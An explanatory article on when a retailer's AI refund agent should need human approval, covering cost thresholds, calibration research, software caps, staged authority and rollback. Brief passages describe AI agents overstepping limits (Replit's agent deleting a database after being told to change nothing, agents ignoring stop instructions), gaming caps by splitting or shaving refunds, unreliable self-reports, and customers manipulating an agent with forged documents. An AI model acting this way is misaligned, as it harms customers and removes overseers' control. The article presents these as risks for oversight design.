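Let p be the share of the agent's proposed refunds that are wrong, and L the loss from each wrong one. If the agent acts alone, its mistakes cost the retailer an average of pL per refund. With p = 2% and L = $30, that is 60 cents.

Now suppose an employee must approve each refund first. Her review costs c, and she stops a share d of the wrong refunds. Wrong refunds that still go out are a share p(1 − d) of all refunds, so each refund costs an average of c + p(1 − d)L. This is less than pL if c < pdL, meaning the review costs less than the average loss it prevents. Requiring approval therefore saves money if L is greater than c/(pd).

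Take a careful review that costs $2, or a little over three minutes of an employee's time.

| Catch rate | Approval pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | $111 |
| 50% | $200 |
| 13.6% | $735 |

For a refund, L is roughly the amount paid, because the retailer rarely gets it back. Even a perfect reviewer would be worth $2 only for refunds above $100, so better reviewers can't justify checking every $30 refund on this calculation. The thresholds are also uncertain if the retailer doesn't know its agent's exact error rate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 3%, the $111 threshold could be as high as $222 (at 1%) or as low as $74 (at 3%).

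### Why weak review doesn't make large refunds safe

The threshold in the last row of the table is high because the review is poor value. The agent makes as many mistakes as before, so a manager should not read the row as permission to let it pay refunds of up to $735 alone. On a $700 refund, the average cost is $14.00 without the review and $14.10 with it. Both costs are high, and the retailer should look for a better arrangement.

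The retailer could improve the review. For a $500 refund, having an employee catch half the mistakes is worth up to $5 per case, so the retailer could pay for more than twice as much review time. It could also have an experienced employee handle the case from the start. Suppose this costs $8 and she is wrong in 1% of cases. The table shows the average cost per case for three sizes of loss.

| | L = $30 | L = $500 | L = $5,000 |
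|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $0.60 | $10.00 | $100.00 |
| Agent with weak review (13.6% caught) | $2.52 | $10.64 | $88.40 |
| Agent with strong review (90% caught) | $2.06 | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Person handles the case | $8.30 | $13.00 | $58.00 |

At $30, the agent alone is cheapest. At $5,000, strong review is by far the best. The weak reviewer passes the threshold test at $5,000, saving the retailer $11.60 per case compared with the agent alone, but the retailer would save another $30.40 by giving the case to a person instead.

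If strong review isn't available, weak review is the cheapest choice only for losses between $735 and $824. Below that range the agent should act alone, and above it a person should handle the case. Tomašev and colleagues, writing about delegation in general, similarly argue that when mistakes have serious consequences, monitoring an AI agent closely can cost so much that using a person is cheaper.

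A reviewer who catches half the agent's mistakes lets 1% of refunds go out wrong, the same as the experienced employee, and costs $6 less. With these numbers, the retailer should choose review over the experienced employee whenever the reviewer's measured catch rate is at least 50%. The table leaves out the agent's fee, which would make the employee slightly more competitive.

### Delay and wrongly blocked refunds

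Approval also makes customers wait, and the employee will sometimes reject a correct refund. Let w be the average cost of the delay, f the share of correct refunds she rejects, and B the cost of each wrong rejection. Approval then costs c + w + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fB, and it saves money if L is greater than (c + w + (1 − p)fB)/(pd).

Suppose one in twelve waiting customers writes in again, which takes $6 of an employee's time. That adds 50 cents per refund. If the reviewer rejects 1% of correct refunds and each mistake costs $20 to sort out, that adds another 20 cents. The three thresholds rise to about $150, $270 and $990.

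Other decisions can have much higher delay costs. If a customer corrects her address an hour before her parcel leaves the warehouse, an approval that takes two hours comes too late, and the parcel goes to the wrong place even though the agent and the employee were both right. The retailer should estimate w separately for each decision on its list.

### Escalating the doubtful cases

The calculation so far treats all $500 refunds alike, although the agent may be almost certain about one and unsure about another. Engineers faced this problem with machines that read printed characters, which could either name a character or reject it as unclear. Chow (1957) weighted errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best design for such a machine. The general rule now named after him comes from a later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

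*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a modern form of Chow's rule, which is to reject a case if the expected loss from deciding it is at least as large as the cost of rejecting it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs 0.2, the machine should decide only when it has more than an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether that chance is 88% or 96%, so the machine only has to determine whether it is above 80%.

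For the retailer, rejecting a case means escalating it to the employee who costs $8 and is wrong 1% of the time. The agent should keep the case if its chance of being wrong is below 1% + $8/L. That limit is 17% for a $50 refund, 2.6% for a $500 refund and about 1.2% for a $5,000 refund. A single rule such as "escalate if less than 90% confident" would escalate too many small refunds and too few large ones.

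Suppose the retailer has tested the agent on 1,000 refunds of $500 and asked it to state its confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 700 | 7 | 1% |
| 97% to 99% | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Below 97% | 100 | 7 | 7% |

If the agent decided all 1,000 cases, its mistakes would cost $10,000. If it escalated the 300 cases in the lower two rows, the seven remaining mistakes would cost $3,500 and the employee would cost $3,900, for a total of $7,400. That is less than the $10,640 it would cost to have a weak reviewer check everything, but much more than the $3,000 it would cost with a strong one.

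In the middle row, the agent stated about 98% confidence and was right 97% of the time. If the retailer had believed the stated figure, it would have let the agent keep these cases, because a 2% error rate is below the 2.6% limit. At the true error rate of 3%, the agent's mistakes cost $15 per case, compared with $13 for the employee. For large refunds, even an error of one percentage point in the agent's confidence can lead to the wrong choice.

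### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right in 80% of the cases in which it states 80% confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities it relies on are wrong, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of cases. The retailer could similarly set one threshold for returned shoes and another for broken vases.

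Language models tend to be overconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and somewhat underconfident on easy ones, as people often are. This is a problem for escalation, because the hard cases are the ones the agent should pass to a person.

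The gap is larger when agents judge whole tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Solutions that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
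| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Newer models have the same problem. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks, and all of them were overconfident. The best calibrated, GLM-5.2, overestimated its chances by 13 percentage points, and the worst, a much smaller model, by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew by two or three points.

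A company can correct inflated confidence if it has enough past cases. If the agent is right only 90% of the time when it states 98%, the company can read "98%" as 90%. But this doesn't help it tell good decisions from bad ones. If an agent states 98% for everything, the correction lowers every estimate to the same number, and the company still can't tell which cases to escalate. Kaddour and colleagues found that such a correction almost eliminated the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates and its actual success rate. Yet when one solution worked and another failed, the model gave the working one a higher estimate only 58% of the time, little better than guessing.

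*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more favorable assessment of ranking. It finds that agents' stated confidence is useful for ordering cases but too high to use as a probability without correction.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the value of good ranking. At Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, they had 16 systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They propose that software accept an answer if the system's stated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise send it to a clinician. The systems were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one in 56% to 71% of comparisons.

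GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were about equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required clinicians to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, mainly because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and on the cases used to set the threshold, it met the target only when clinicians reviewed every case.

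The clinicians in this study were hypothetical. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that the clinicians would resolve 90% of the cases they received, and calculated how far that rate could fall before each system missed the target. It could fall to 68% with Sonnet 5, but only to 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna.

Evidence from customer service is less encouraging. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested several ways to measure confidence on the newer version of τ-bench, mostly with small models. One was to ask the model whether it had succeeded. For GPT-4o mini, this ranked a success above a failure 85% of the time in the telecom tasks, 71% in retail and 40% in airline, which is worse than guessing. Some of these figures are rough because they rest on only a dozen successes or failures, but no method worked well for every model and company.

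Bouchard and Chauhan often got better results by running each task three more times and checking whether the agent did the same thing. The retailer could do this only in a copy of its database, because the extra runs might otherwise pay the refund again. Bouchard and Chauhan also measured confidence at the end of a task, when a real refund might already have gone out. They warn against relying on any of these measures to block harmful actions until a company has tested it on its own cases.

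Developers can also train an agent to state its confidence more accurately. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step with 1 − (s − Y)², where s is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of success. If it succeeds 70% of the time, it earns an average of 0.79 by stating 70%, but only 0.70 by stating 100%. In simulated household tasks, training reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to under 12. Afterwards the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. An agent trained this way might learn that gift returns are difficult, which the retailer could also learn from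 its test results, but not notice when it was mishandling a particular one.

The retailer can set its threshold from results instead of relying on the agent's stated confidence. *LoMASA* (2026), which describes an assistant that prepares price quotes for business customers, uses the lowest threshold that keeps errors among accepted decisions within a chosen limit. With a limit of 1.5%, the retailer would accept every decision with a stated confidence of 97% or more, because 13 of those 900 decisions (1.4%) were wrong. This works even if the agent's confidence is inflated, as long as higher confidence goes with fewer mistakes.

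A threshold that just meets the target on old cases may miss it on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose each threshold on half of their cases, aiming five percentage points above the target, and tested it on the other half. Across their range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed, compared with 46% without the margin.

### Whether the person would do better

The escalation example assumed that the employee is wrong in only 1% of the cases she receives. But if the agent is unsure because the facts are unclear, she may be unsure too. Suppose she gets 4% of the 300 escalated refunds wrong. Escalating them would then cost the retailer $8,400, which is more than the $6,500 that the agent's own mistakes on them would have cost.

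Chow's rule uses a fixed cost for rejecting a case. Research on *learning to defer* accounts for how well a person would do on each case, which a system can learn from its own and the person's past decisions. In one experiment in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a program sorted pictures into 100 categories and could pass any picture to a simulated expert. The expert was right 94% of the time in some categories and guessed in the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, a program trained to recognise the expert's strengths was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that deferred based on its own confidence.

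The gain was small, and the retailer may be able to get most of it without training anything. It can compare the error rates of the agent and its clerks for each type of refund, and send a type to the clerks only if that lowers the total cost. It could also choose what information to show the clerks. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that a system picks both the expert and the information the expert receives, taking into account the cost of each. Paying a dollar to look up a customer's previous claims might be worthwhile for a broken vase, but not for shoes that the warehouse has already scanned.

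### Where an average error rate misleads

An average error rate of 2% can combine cases with very different error rates. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) notes that many customer requests are straightforward, but a meaningful share are hard because, for example, the customer has several connected goals or a fallback request if the first is impossible. Suppose the agent is wrong in 0.5% of simple refunds, which make up 90% of the total, and in 15.5% of complicated ones. The average is still 2%, and with a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes, the threshold for review is still $111. But the correct threshold is $444 for simple refunds and about $14 for complicated ones. If the retailer used $111 for both, it would waste money reviewing a simple $200 refund and lose money by not reviewing a complicated $50 one.

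The average is also a poor guide to mistakes that repeat. Suppose the retailer extends its return deadline for gifts after Christmas, when returns peak. The agent applies the extension to all purchases and pays 500 refunds a day that it should refuse. If the retailer notices after three days and the refunds average $30, it has lost $45,000. At a 2% error rate and the usual 300 refunds a day, ordinary mistakes cost $180 a day and would take 250 days to add up to as much.

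The 2% came from tests before the rule changed, so it doesn't include this risk. If the retailer expects one such mistake a year, it should add about 41 cents to the cost of each refund. A $30 refund by the agent alone then costs $1.01, which is still less than the $2.06 with strong review. But the formula understates the benefit of approval here. It counts only $30 saved for each wrong refund an employee stops, although stopping the first one could lead her to discover the problem and prevent hundreds more.

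A later audit offers the same benefit for less money. Checking 20 refunds a day at $2 each costs $14,600 a year. Catching the mistake after one day instead of three saves $30,000, so the audit pays for itself if it does this about once every two years.

In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, Mills (2026) quotes Maik Taro Wehmeyer, who runs a company that sells software for automating such decisions. Wehmeyer warns that a bank can automate more of its work and do worse if the system approves bad loans. He suggests watching for changes in the ratio of approvals to refusals. If the retailer's agent usually grants 80% of requests and suddenly grants 95%, the retailer should find out why.

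### Rare, large losses

Suppose the agent changes 10,000 account e-mail addresses a year. In an ordinary year, thieves use these changes to take over ten accounts. Each takeover costs the retailer $1,500, so the average loss is $1.50 per change. But a gang that finds a story the agent always accepts might take over 1,000 accounts in a weekend, which would cost the retailer $1.5 million.

If the chance of this is 1% a year, the average loss is about $3 per change, and a $2 check that stopped the thieves would be worth the money. But if the chance is 0.1%, the average loss is $1.65, and the check would cost more than it saved. The retailer can't find out which estimate is right by testing, because the gang's story is one that its testers haven't thought of.

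In an average, a 1% chance of losing $1.5 million also counts as no worse than a certain loss of $15,000. This is reasonable for a company that could absorb the larger loss, but a small retailer might go bankrupt. In Chatrath and colleagues' method, a company can limit severe losses, for example by capping its *conditional value at risk*, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. With a 1% chance of the gang succeeding, the retailer's average loss in the worst 5% of years is $312,000. If it can afford only $100,000, it has to change the arrangement, even if the current one is the cheapest on average.

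This measure depends on the same guess about the gang, and it falls to about $45,000 if that guess is 0.1%. The retailer would be safer if it limited how many addresses the agent can change in a day, because that reduces the possible loss however likely the attack is.

### Losses that fall on customers

When the agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, the retailer keeps $40. Suppose a quarter of these customers never return, and each would have brought in $60 of profit. The retailer loses an average of $15 in future profit per wrong refusal, which leaves it $25 better off. If it counts only its own gains and losses in the formula, L is negative, and a less accurate agent looks better.

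Adding the customer's loss to the retailer's doesn't fully solve this, because her $40 loss and its $40 gain cancel out, leaving only the lost profit and her wasted time. The refusal would then count as a minor inconvenience. The better reason to count her $40 is that it belongs to her, so the retailer can't claim it as a gain. L should therefore include what the company owes the customer, any further harm to her, and the company's own losses, without subtracting money it has wrongly kept. In this example, L is at least $55.

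This still requires some judgement. A customer may value her order history at far more than the retailer would pay to restore it, and $40 matters more to some people than to others. To be cautious, the retailer could count customers' losses double, which would halve the threshold for approval when the customer bears the whole loss.

### Rights as limits on the calculation

The formula can justify treating some customers unfairly, even with a generous estimate of their losses. Suppose one customer in ten writes in a language that the agent handles badly. The agent wrongly refuses 11% of these customers' valid refunds and 1% of everyone else's, so the average is again 2%. If each wrongful refusal causes a loss of $15, the mistakes cost an average of $1.65 per case in the disadvantaged group, while approval by a strong reviewer costs $2.17. Because review costs more, the formula favours leaving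 these decisions to the agent. The customers who keep losing refunds they are owed could reasonably object that saving money on reviewers doesn't excuse the unequal treatment.

By the same calculation, hearing appeals can cost more than it saves. If only 1% of refusals are wrong and each wrong refusal costs a customer $55, hearing an appeal against every refusal would prevent an average loss of 55 cents per appeal and cost several dollars per appeal. On these numbers, the retailer should abolish appeals, but customers with valid claims would then have no remedy.

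The retailer can avoid such results by treating certain rights as conditions that any arrangement must meet. It first rules out arrangements that the law forbids, then those that give customers no way to contest a refusal or that serve one group much worse than the rest. Finally, it chooses the cheapest of those that remain. Chatrath and colleagues' method similarly looks for the lowest-cost policy among those that reach a required level of reliability.

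The retailer still has to decide how much to spend on providing rights. It can use the calculation to decide whether an employee should answer appeals within one day or three, and whether to hire a translator or send the affected customers straight to a clerk who speaks their language.

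## Enforcing the limits and widening them in stages

Suppose the retailer's calculation favours letting the agent pay refunds of up to $50 without human approval. The retailer could write this limit into the agent's instructions or program its payment software to reject any larger refund. Both limits work as long as the agent follows its instructions, but only the software limit still holds if the agent makes a mistake or a customer talks it into an exception.

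### Why an instruction is weaker than a software limit

The model reads its instructions together with the rest of the conversation, including the customer's messages. It usually follows the instructions, but a forged document or a long argument can still lead it to request an $80 refund that exceeds its limit. Payment software that checks each request against a stored limit will reject the refund however persuasive the customer was, because it never reads the conversation.

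OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from a software security non-profit, names three causes of damage by agents. An agent may have functions it doesn't need, such as the ability to delete documents when it only has to read them. Its permissions may be too broad, for example if it looks up one customer's file through an account that can open everyone's. Or it may take damaging actions without an independent check. OWASP recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check every one and decide whether to allow it, instead of trusting the model's judgement. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's 2026 ranking of risks from language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

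Software limits can have gaps too. Anthropic's training course *AI in the PR review loop* warns of one on GitHub, a site where many programmers store and review code. A team can require one approval before a change goes through, but GitHub may count a bot's approval, so the team has to require a person's approval specifically. The retailer has the same problem if the agent can reach the button that approves large refunds. That button should work only from an employee's own login.

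OWASP mostly covers what the software should do. Singapore's government published a broader framework for AI agents in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary and covers agents from outside suppliers, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents. A retailer that buys its agent therefore still has to decide what the agent may do.

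### Before the money moves

The retailer should first remove every tool the agent doesn't need, including any that its programmers tried out and forgot to disconnect. It can split the tool for updating customer details into separate tools for phone numbers, delivery addresses and e-mail addresses, and set a different limit for each. Once a customer has identified herself, the retailer's software, not the model, should attach her customer number to every request. If the agent then enters a stranger's order number by mistake, the request fails.

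A cap on each refund doesn't stop the agent from paying ten refunds of $45 to the same person, so the retailer also needs caps per customer and per day. It normally refunds $9,000 a day and might set the daily cap at $12,000. In the earlier example of the misapplied gift deadline, 500 wrong refunds a day on top of the usual 300 cost $45,000 in three days. With the cap, the agent would have paid about $7,500 in wrong refunds on the first day before the software stopped it. If the retailer then found the cause, it would have avoided the rest of the loss. The software must subtract each refund from the daily allowance before paying it, or the agent could spend the last $40 twice in two simultaneous conversations.

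To prevent duplicate payments, the software can give each refund a reference number derived from the order and the item. If a request times out and the agent sends it again, the payment service matches the number and returns the earlier result. The model shouldn't generate this number, because it might produce a different one on the second attempt. Tying the number to the item also prevents a second refund if the customer starts a new chat and asks again.

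Some wrong requests satisfy all of these limits. For example, a customer might send forged board minutes declaring everything free, and the agent might then request a $45 refund. An automated checker can compare the request with the conversation and the order, and block it. Anthropic's checker missed about one dangerous command in nine, so a checker should be used in addition to the fixed limits, not in place of them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes this arrangement at two of Anthropic's customers. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, forbid the most dangerous commands and use the checker to review the rest. Gusto first restricts what its agents can access, then has the checker review their requests. If the retailer's checker fails to respond, the refund should wait for an employee.

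### After the agent has acted

The retailer's software should keep the log, because an agent's own account of its actions can be wrong. Each entry should contain the request, the result, and the versions of the model, instructions and refund policy in use. According to OWASP, logs and limits on the number of actions reduce damage but don't prevent it. These measures help only if someone reads the log before the damage grows.

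Each entry should also explain how to undo the action. One of Anthropic's programming agents posts such an explanation after every change it makes, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). The retailer can also make some actions easier to undo, such as by holding refunds for an hour before sending them to the bank, so that an employee who notices a mistake can cancel the whole batch. Few customers would mind, since card refunds often take days to arrive anyway.

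The stop switch should cut off the agent's access to its tools, because an agent may not follow an instruction to stop. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database after he had told it to change nothing.

When a business stops an agent, it also has to stop the requests already in the queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes numbering each version of an agent's authority. In the paper's example, a trading agent places an order under version 41. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit under version 42, so the software rejects the order. Shajari tested the method only in simulated trading, but the retailer could use the same idea. If it lowers the refund cap from $50 to $20, a $45 refund still in the queue should go to an employee.

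A manager will hesitate to use the switch if nobody can take over the work. At ten minutes each, 300 refunds a day would take employees 50 hours. If the agent still prepares the refunds and employees only approve them, the work takes five hours. Requiring approval before each refund again is therefore an easier first response than switching the agent off, unless the agent's proposals are too poor to save any time.

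The head of customer service, who is responsible for the agent's refund decisions, should be the only person who can raise a cap or restart the agent. Anyone on duty should be able to stop it. ITWeb suggests rehearsing a failure before release to find out who would investigate, who would authorise compensation and who could suspend the agent. The retailer might hold its rehearsal on a Sunday night, when the agent is working and the head of customer service is probably asleep.

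### The retailer's authority table

The table below turns the earlier ratings, legal checks and costs into limits. The amounts are invented. Refunds, discounts, store credit and free replacements share one row and one cap.

| Decision | The agent does alone | An employee approves first | The agent may never | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Explain orders and the published policy | Offer an exception to the policy | Promise money the refund tool has not accepted | 30 messages, then an employee takes over |
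| Change a delivery address | Orders up to $200 still in the warehouse | Larger orders, or accounts with a new e-mail address | Redirect a parcel that has left | One change per order, 60 a day |
| Give a refund, discount, credit or replacement | Up to $50 if company records confirm the claim, or $15 on the customer's word | Larger amounts, up to $500 | Pay to a different card, or give back more than the customer paid | $100 per customer a month, $12,000 a day |
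| Refuse a refund | Returns after the deadline, unless the customer reports a fault | Reported faults and suspected fraud | Reject an appeal or a request for a person | 100 a day |
| Close an account | At the customer's request, with 60 days to restore it | Accounts with store credit or an open order | Erase the data, or close an account for suspected abuse | 20 a day |
| Change the account's e-mail address | Nothing | Every change, after the customer enters a code sent to her phone | Make the change without the code | 40 a day |

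The cap on e-mail changes limits the loss if thieves get past both the code and the employee. With a cap of 40 a day, the gang in the earlier example could take over at most 80 accounts in a weekend instead of 1,000, and the retailer would lose $120,000 instead of $1.5 million. The cap would also delay real customers that weekend, but they could change their e-mail addresses on Monday.

The payment software can't enforce the rule about promises, because the agent makes them in ordinary messages. The retailer can reduce the risk by having the software write any sentence that states a refund amount, using the figure the payment service has accepted. A checker can hold other messages that offer money. Some promises will still get through, particularly vague ones such as "we'll make this right".

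### Releasing refunds in stages

The retailer shouldn't give the agent all of this authority on the first day. The next table shows how the retailer could phase in the agent's authority over refunds that the retailer's records confirm. The authority table corresponds to the stage with the $50 cap.

| Stage | What the agent pays alone | Daily cap | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
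| Observe mode | Nothing | $0 | The agent passes tests in a copy of the database |
| Small share | One in ten refunds up to $20, chosen at random | $160 | 100 observed cases up to $20, at most five wrong |
| Low cap | Refunds up to $20 | $1,600 | Four weeks without a withdrawal of authority, and no clear rise in repeat contacts |
| Medium cap | Refunds up to $50 | $12,000 | 250 observed cases of $20 to $50, at most five wrong |
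| Higher cap | Refunds up to $100 | $14,000 | 500 observed cases of $50 to $100, at most five wrong |

The retailer needs five cases for every dollar of the cap, a ratio that follows from the cost of review. If five of 100 cases are wrong, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 10.5%, which on a $20 refund means an average loss of at most $2.10. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes would prevent at most $1.89 of that loss, less than the $2 her review costs. At a $50 cap, the error rate must be 2.5 times lower for the same result, so the retailer needs 2.5 times as many cases with no more than five mistakes. If it counts customers' losses double, it needs ten cases per dollar.

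The cases have to involve refunds of the size the retailer is about to let the agent issue, so the agent stays in observe mode for refunds above its current cap.

If the retailer chooses the small share at random, it can fairly compare those refunds with the ones employees still handle. If ten customers a day fall into the agent's share, the retailer will have 280 cases after four weeks, enough to detect a rise in repeat contacts from 20% to 30%, but not to 22%. In later stages, the retailer can keep a random 5% of refunds with employees to preserve the comparison.

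Further stages may not be worth the trouble. A cap of $200 would require 1,000 cases, and a retailer with five such refunds a day would need 200 days to collect them. It would then save at most $10 a day in reviews.

### Taking authority back

The retailer should decide in advance which events will lead it to reduce the agent's authority. Otherwise, a manager who has promised savings may find reasons to delay the reduction.

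| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A duplicate payment, a payment above a cap or a change to the wrong customer's record | Switch off the tool at once |
| Refunds reach the daily cap | Employees approve the rest, and the owner investigates the same day |
| At least three of the day's 20 audited refunds are wrong | Go back one stage |
| Repeat contacts stay five points above those for employees' refunds for a month | Go back one stage |
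| The model, instructions, tools or refund policy change | Return the affected decisions to observe mode |

A single case triggers the rule in the first row because the software should have made it impossible. Audit results need a higher threshold, since even a good agent makes some mistakes. With an error rate of 2%, a daily sample of 20 would include at least three wrong refunds by chance on about one day in 140. If the error rate rose to 10%, there would be a 93% chance of triggering the rule within a week.

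The software should pick the 20 refunds at random from closed cases. Employees can also investigate suspicious refunds, but these shouldn't count towards the error rate because they would make it look too high. The auditor should also read about ten closed cases without a refund, to look for wrong refusals and careless promises.

After a change of model or policy, the retailer needs 350 cases to restore the $50 cap. It can collect them in about two days, and checking them costs $700 at $2 each.

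The retailer may not know that anything has changed, however. Tenki, a cloud company, describes an Anthropic review of a decline in quality in spring 2026. Three changes to the product caused the decline, although the models had not changed. Two of those changes did not appear in any published list. The retailer should therefore run a fixed set of test cases every day, even when its vendor has announced no changes.

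### Passing a case to an employee

Employees take over a case when it exceeds the agent's cap, when the business has withdrawn the agent's authority to handle it, or when the customer asks for a person. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* lists what should be passed on with each case, including the conversation, the actions the agent has taken, the reason for the handoff and the name of the person who must act next. Without this information, the customer has to explain the problem again.

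Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a broken vase and the agent requests an $80 refund, which the software rejects. The employee should see the photograph, the order, the reason for the rejection and whether the agent promised the customer the $80. If the payment request times out instead, the screen should show that its result is unknown, so that she doesn't pay the refund twice. She must also have the authority to settle the case, as with appeals.

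### Claude Ship: a model that approves software

Anthropic's Claude Ship, launched as a test version in November 2026, can let a model make the final decision in another line of work, software development. Programmers propose a change to a program by submitting a *pull request*, and a colleague normally reviews the change before merging it into the main version. One of Claude Ship's agents looks for faults, another repairs them, and a third, Claude Approvals, can approve the result. According to The Tech Portal, a team can choose settings that let a change go from proposal to merged code without human involvement.

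The team writes a policy on which changes Claude may approve and which need a person's approval. Because the policy is in plain language and a model interprets it, it is more like an instruction than a $50 limit. The team sets the firm limit in GitHub's own rules, which determine whether Claude's approval is enough to merge a change.

In an October blog post, summarised in @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, Anthropic described how its Claude Code team approves code changes. A model sorts each change into one of three risk tiers. Low-risk changes, such as documentation wording, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. A second model can request human review even when the tier doesn't require it. The retailer can instead base many of its limits on amounts or warehouse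 scans, which leaves less room for a model to misjudge the risk.

Anthropic advises most customers to run Claude Approvals in observe mode first and require its approval for merging only later. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports that Anthropic also warns the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues".

Between June and September 2026, the Claude Code team merged more than twice as many changes, while the share it later reversed fell by more than 40%. These are Anthropic's own figures, and nobody has independently checked them. Claude's review was only one of several safeguards, so the figures don't isolate its effect. The number of reversals can also rise even when the share falls. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes. For a retailer, the same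 shifts in the number of decisions and the error rate would mean 20% more customers with a wrong decision.

Comparing automatic and human approvals can also mislead when the automatic system handles lower-risk cases. Changes handled by RADAR, Meta's system for approving code, were reversed a third as often as other changes. Vaughan (2026) points out in *RADAR at Meta* that the system approves only changes it classifies as low-risk, so a lower rate is expected. The retailer's agent will likewise look better than the clerks if it handles the returned shoes while they handle the broken vases.

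The Claude Code team's retesting would suit the retailer well. The team collected past changes that had caused failures or that it had to reverse, and it reruns its AI reviewer on them every day and after any change to the reviewer's model, tools or instructions. The retailer can build a similar collection from its agent's wrong refunds. The team has no automatic mechanism that tightens approval when reversals or failures rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes through without a person's approval. The retailer's withdrawal rules would give it such a mechanism from the start.

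Anthropic can undo mistakes in software more fully than the retailer can undo mistakes with customers. It can switch off a faulty feature or reinstall an earlier version. A retailer can restore a closed account, but the customer has still lost an afternoon trying to log in, and a birthday present sent to the wrong address will still be late. Software faults also tend to be noticed because they cause failed tests or crashes, while a customer wrongly refused a refund may shop elsewhere without complaining.

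Even some enthusiastic users of automatic approval make an exception for messages to other people, which the retailer's agent sends all day. An engineering manager at the health company Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured Claude Code's checker not to approve e-mails or chat messages to others.

Anthropic usually lets its own employees use a new feature before customers get it, and the retailer could similarly have the agent handle its employees' purchases first. Employees are more likely to report a strange answer than to stop shopping there, though few would try to cheat their employer.

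### Signs that the limits are failing

The Claude Code team tracks reversals and failures alongside the time people spend on reviews. If reversals and failures rise, @IT explains, the team has only moved the work elsewhere. The retailer can check for the same problem by counting repeat contacts. If the share of refund customers who write again within a week rises from 20% to 26%, 300 refunds a day produce 18 additional contacts. At ten minutes each, they take employees three hours, which the retailer should subtract from its savings. The cause may be a slow bank rather than the agent, but then customers whose refunds were handled by an employee should also write again more often.

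If an agent that used to escalate 30 cases a day to employees now escalates ten, it may have improved, or a new version of the model may be more confident without being more accurate. To find out which, an auditor can check how the agent decided recent cases of the kind it used to escalate, such as broken goods with no photograph.

Employees who approve refunds within seconds may not be reviewing them. Speed alone doesn't prove this, since some evidence, such as a warehouse scan of returned shoes, takes only a moment to read. But if the log shows that an employee approved a claim for a broken vase in four seconds without opening the photograph, she can't have checked the damage. The retailer should then test again how many planted mistakes she catches and consider sending her fewer cases.

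Refunds that bunch just below the cap are another warning sign. If the retailer usually pays about 20 refunds a day between $45 and $50 and suddenly pays 60, customers may have discovered the limit and adjusted their claims. The agent may also be splitting a $90 refund into two payments of $45, which a cap per order would prevent. Or it may be offering $50 to customers who are owed $60, to avoid an escalation. Those customers lose $10 each, and the retailer should count these underpayments as errors even though they save it money. If the retailer raises the cap without finding the cause, refunds will probably bunch below the new one.
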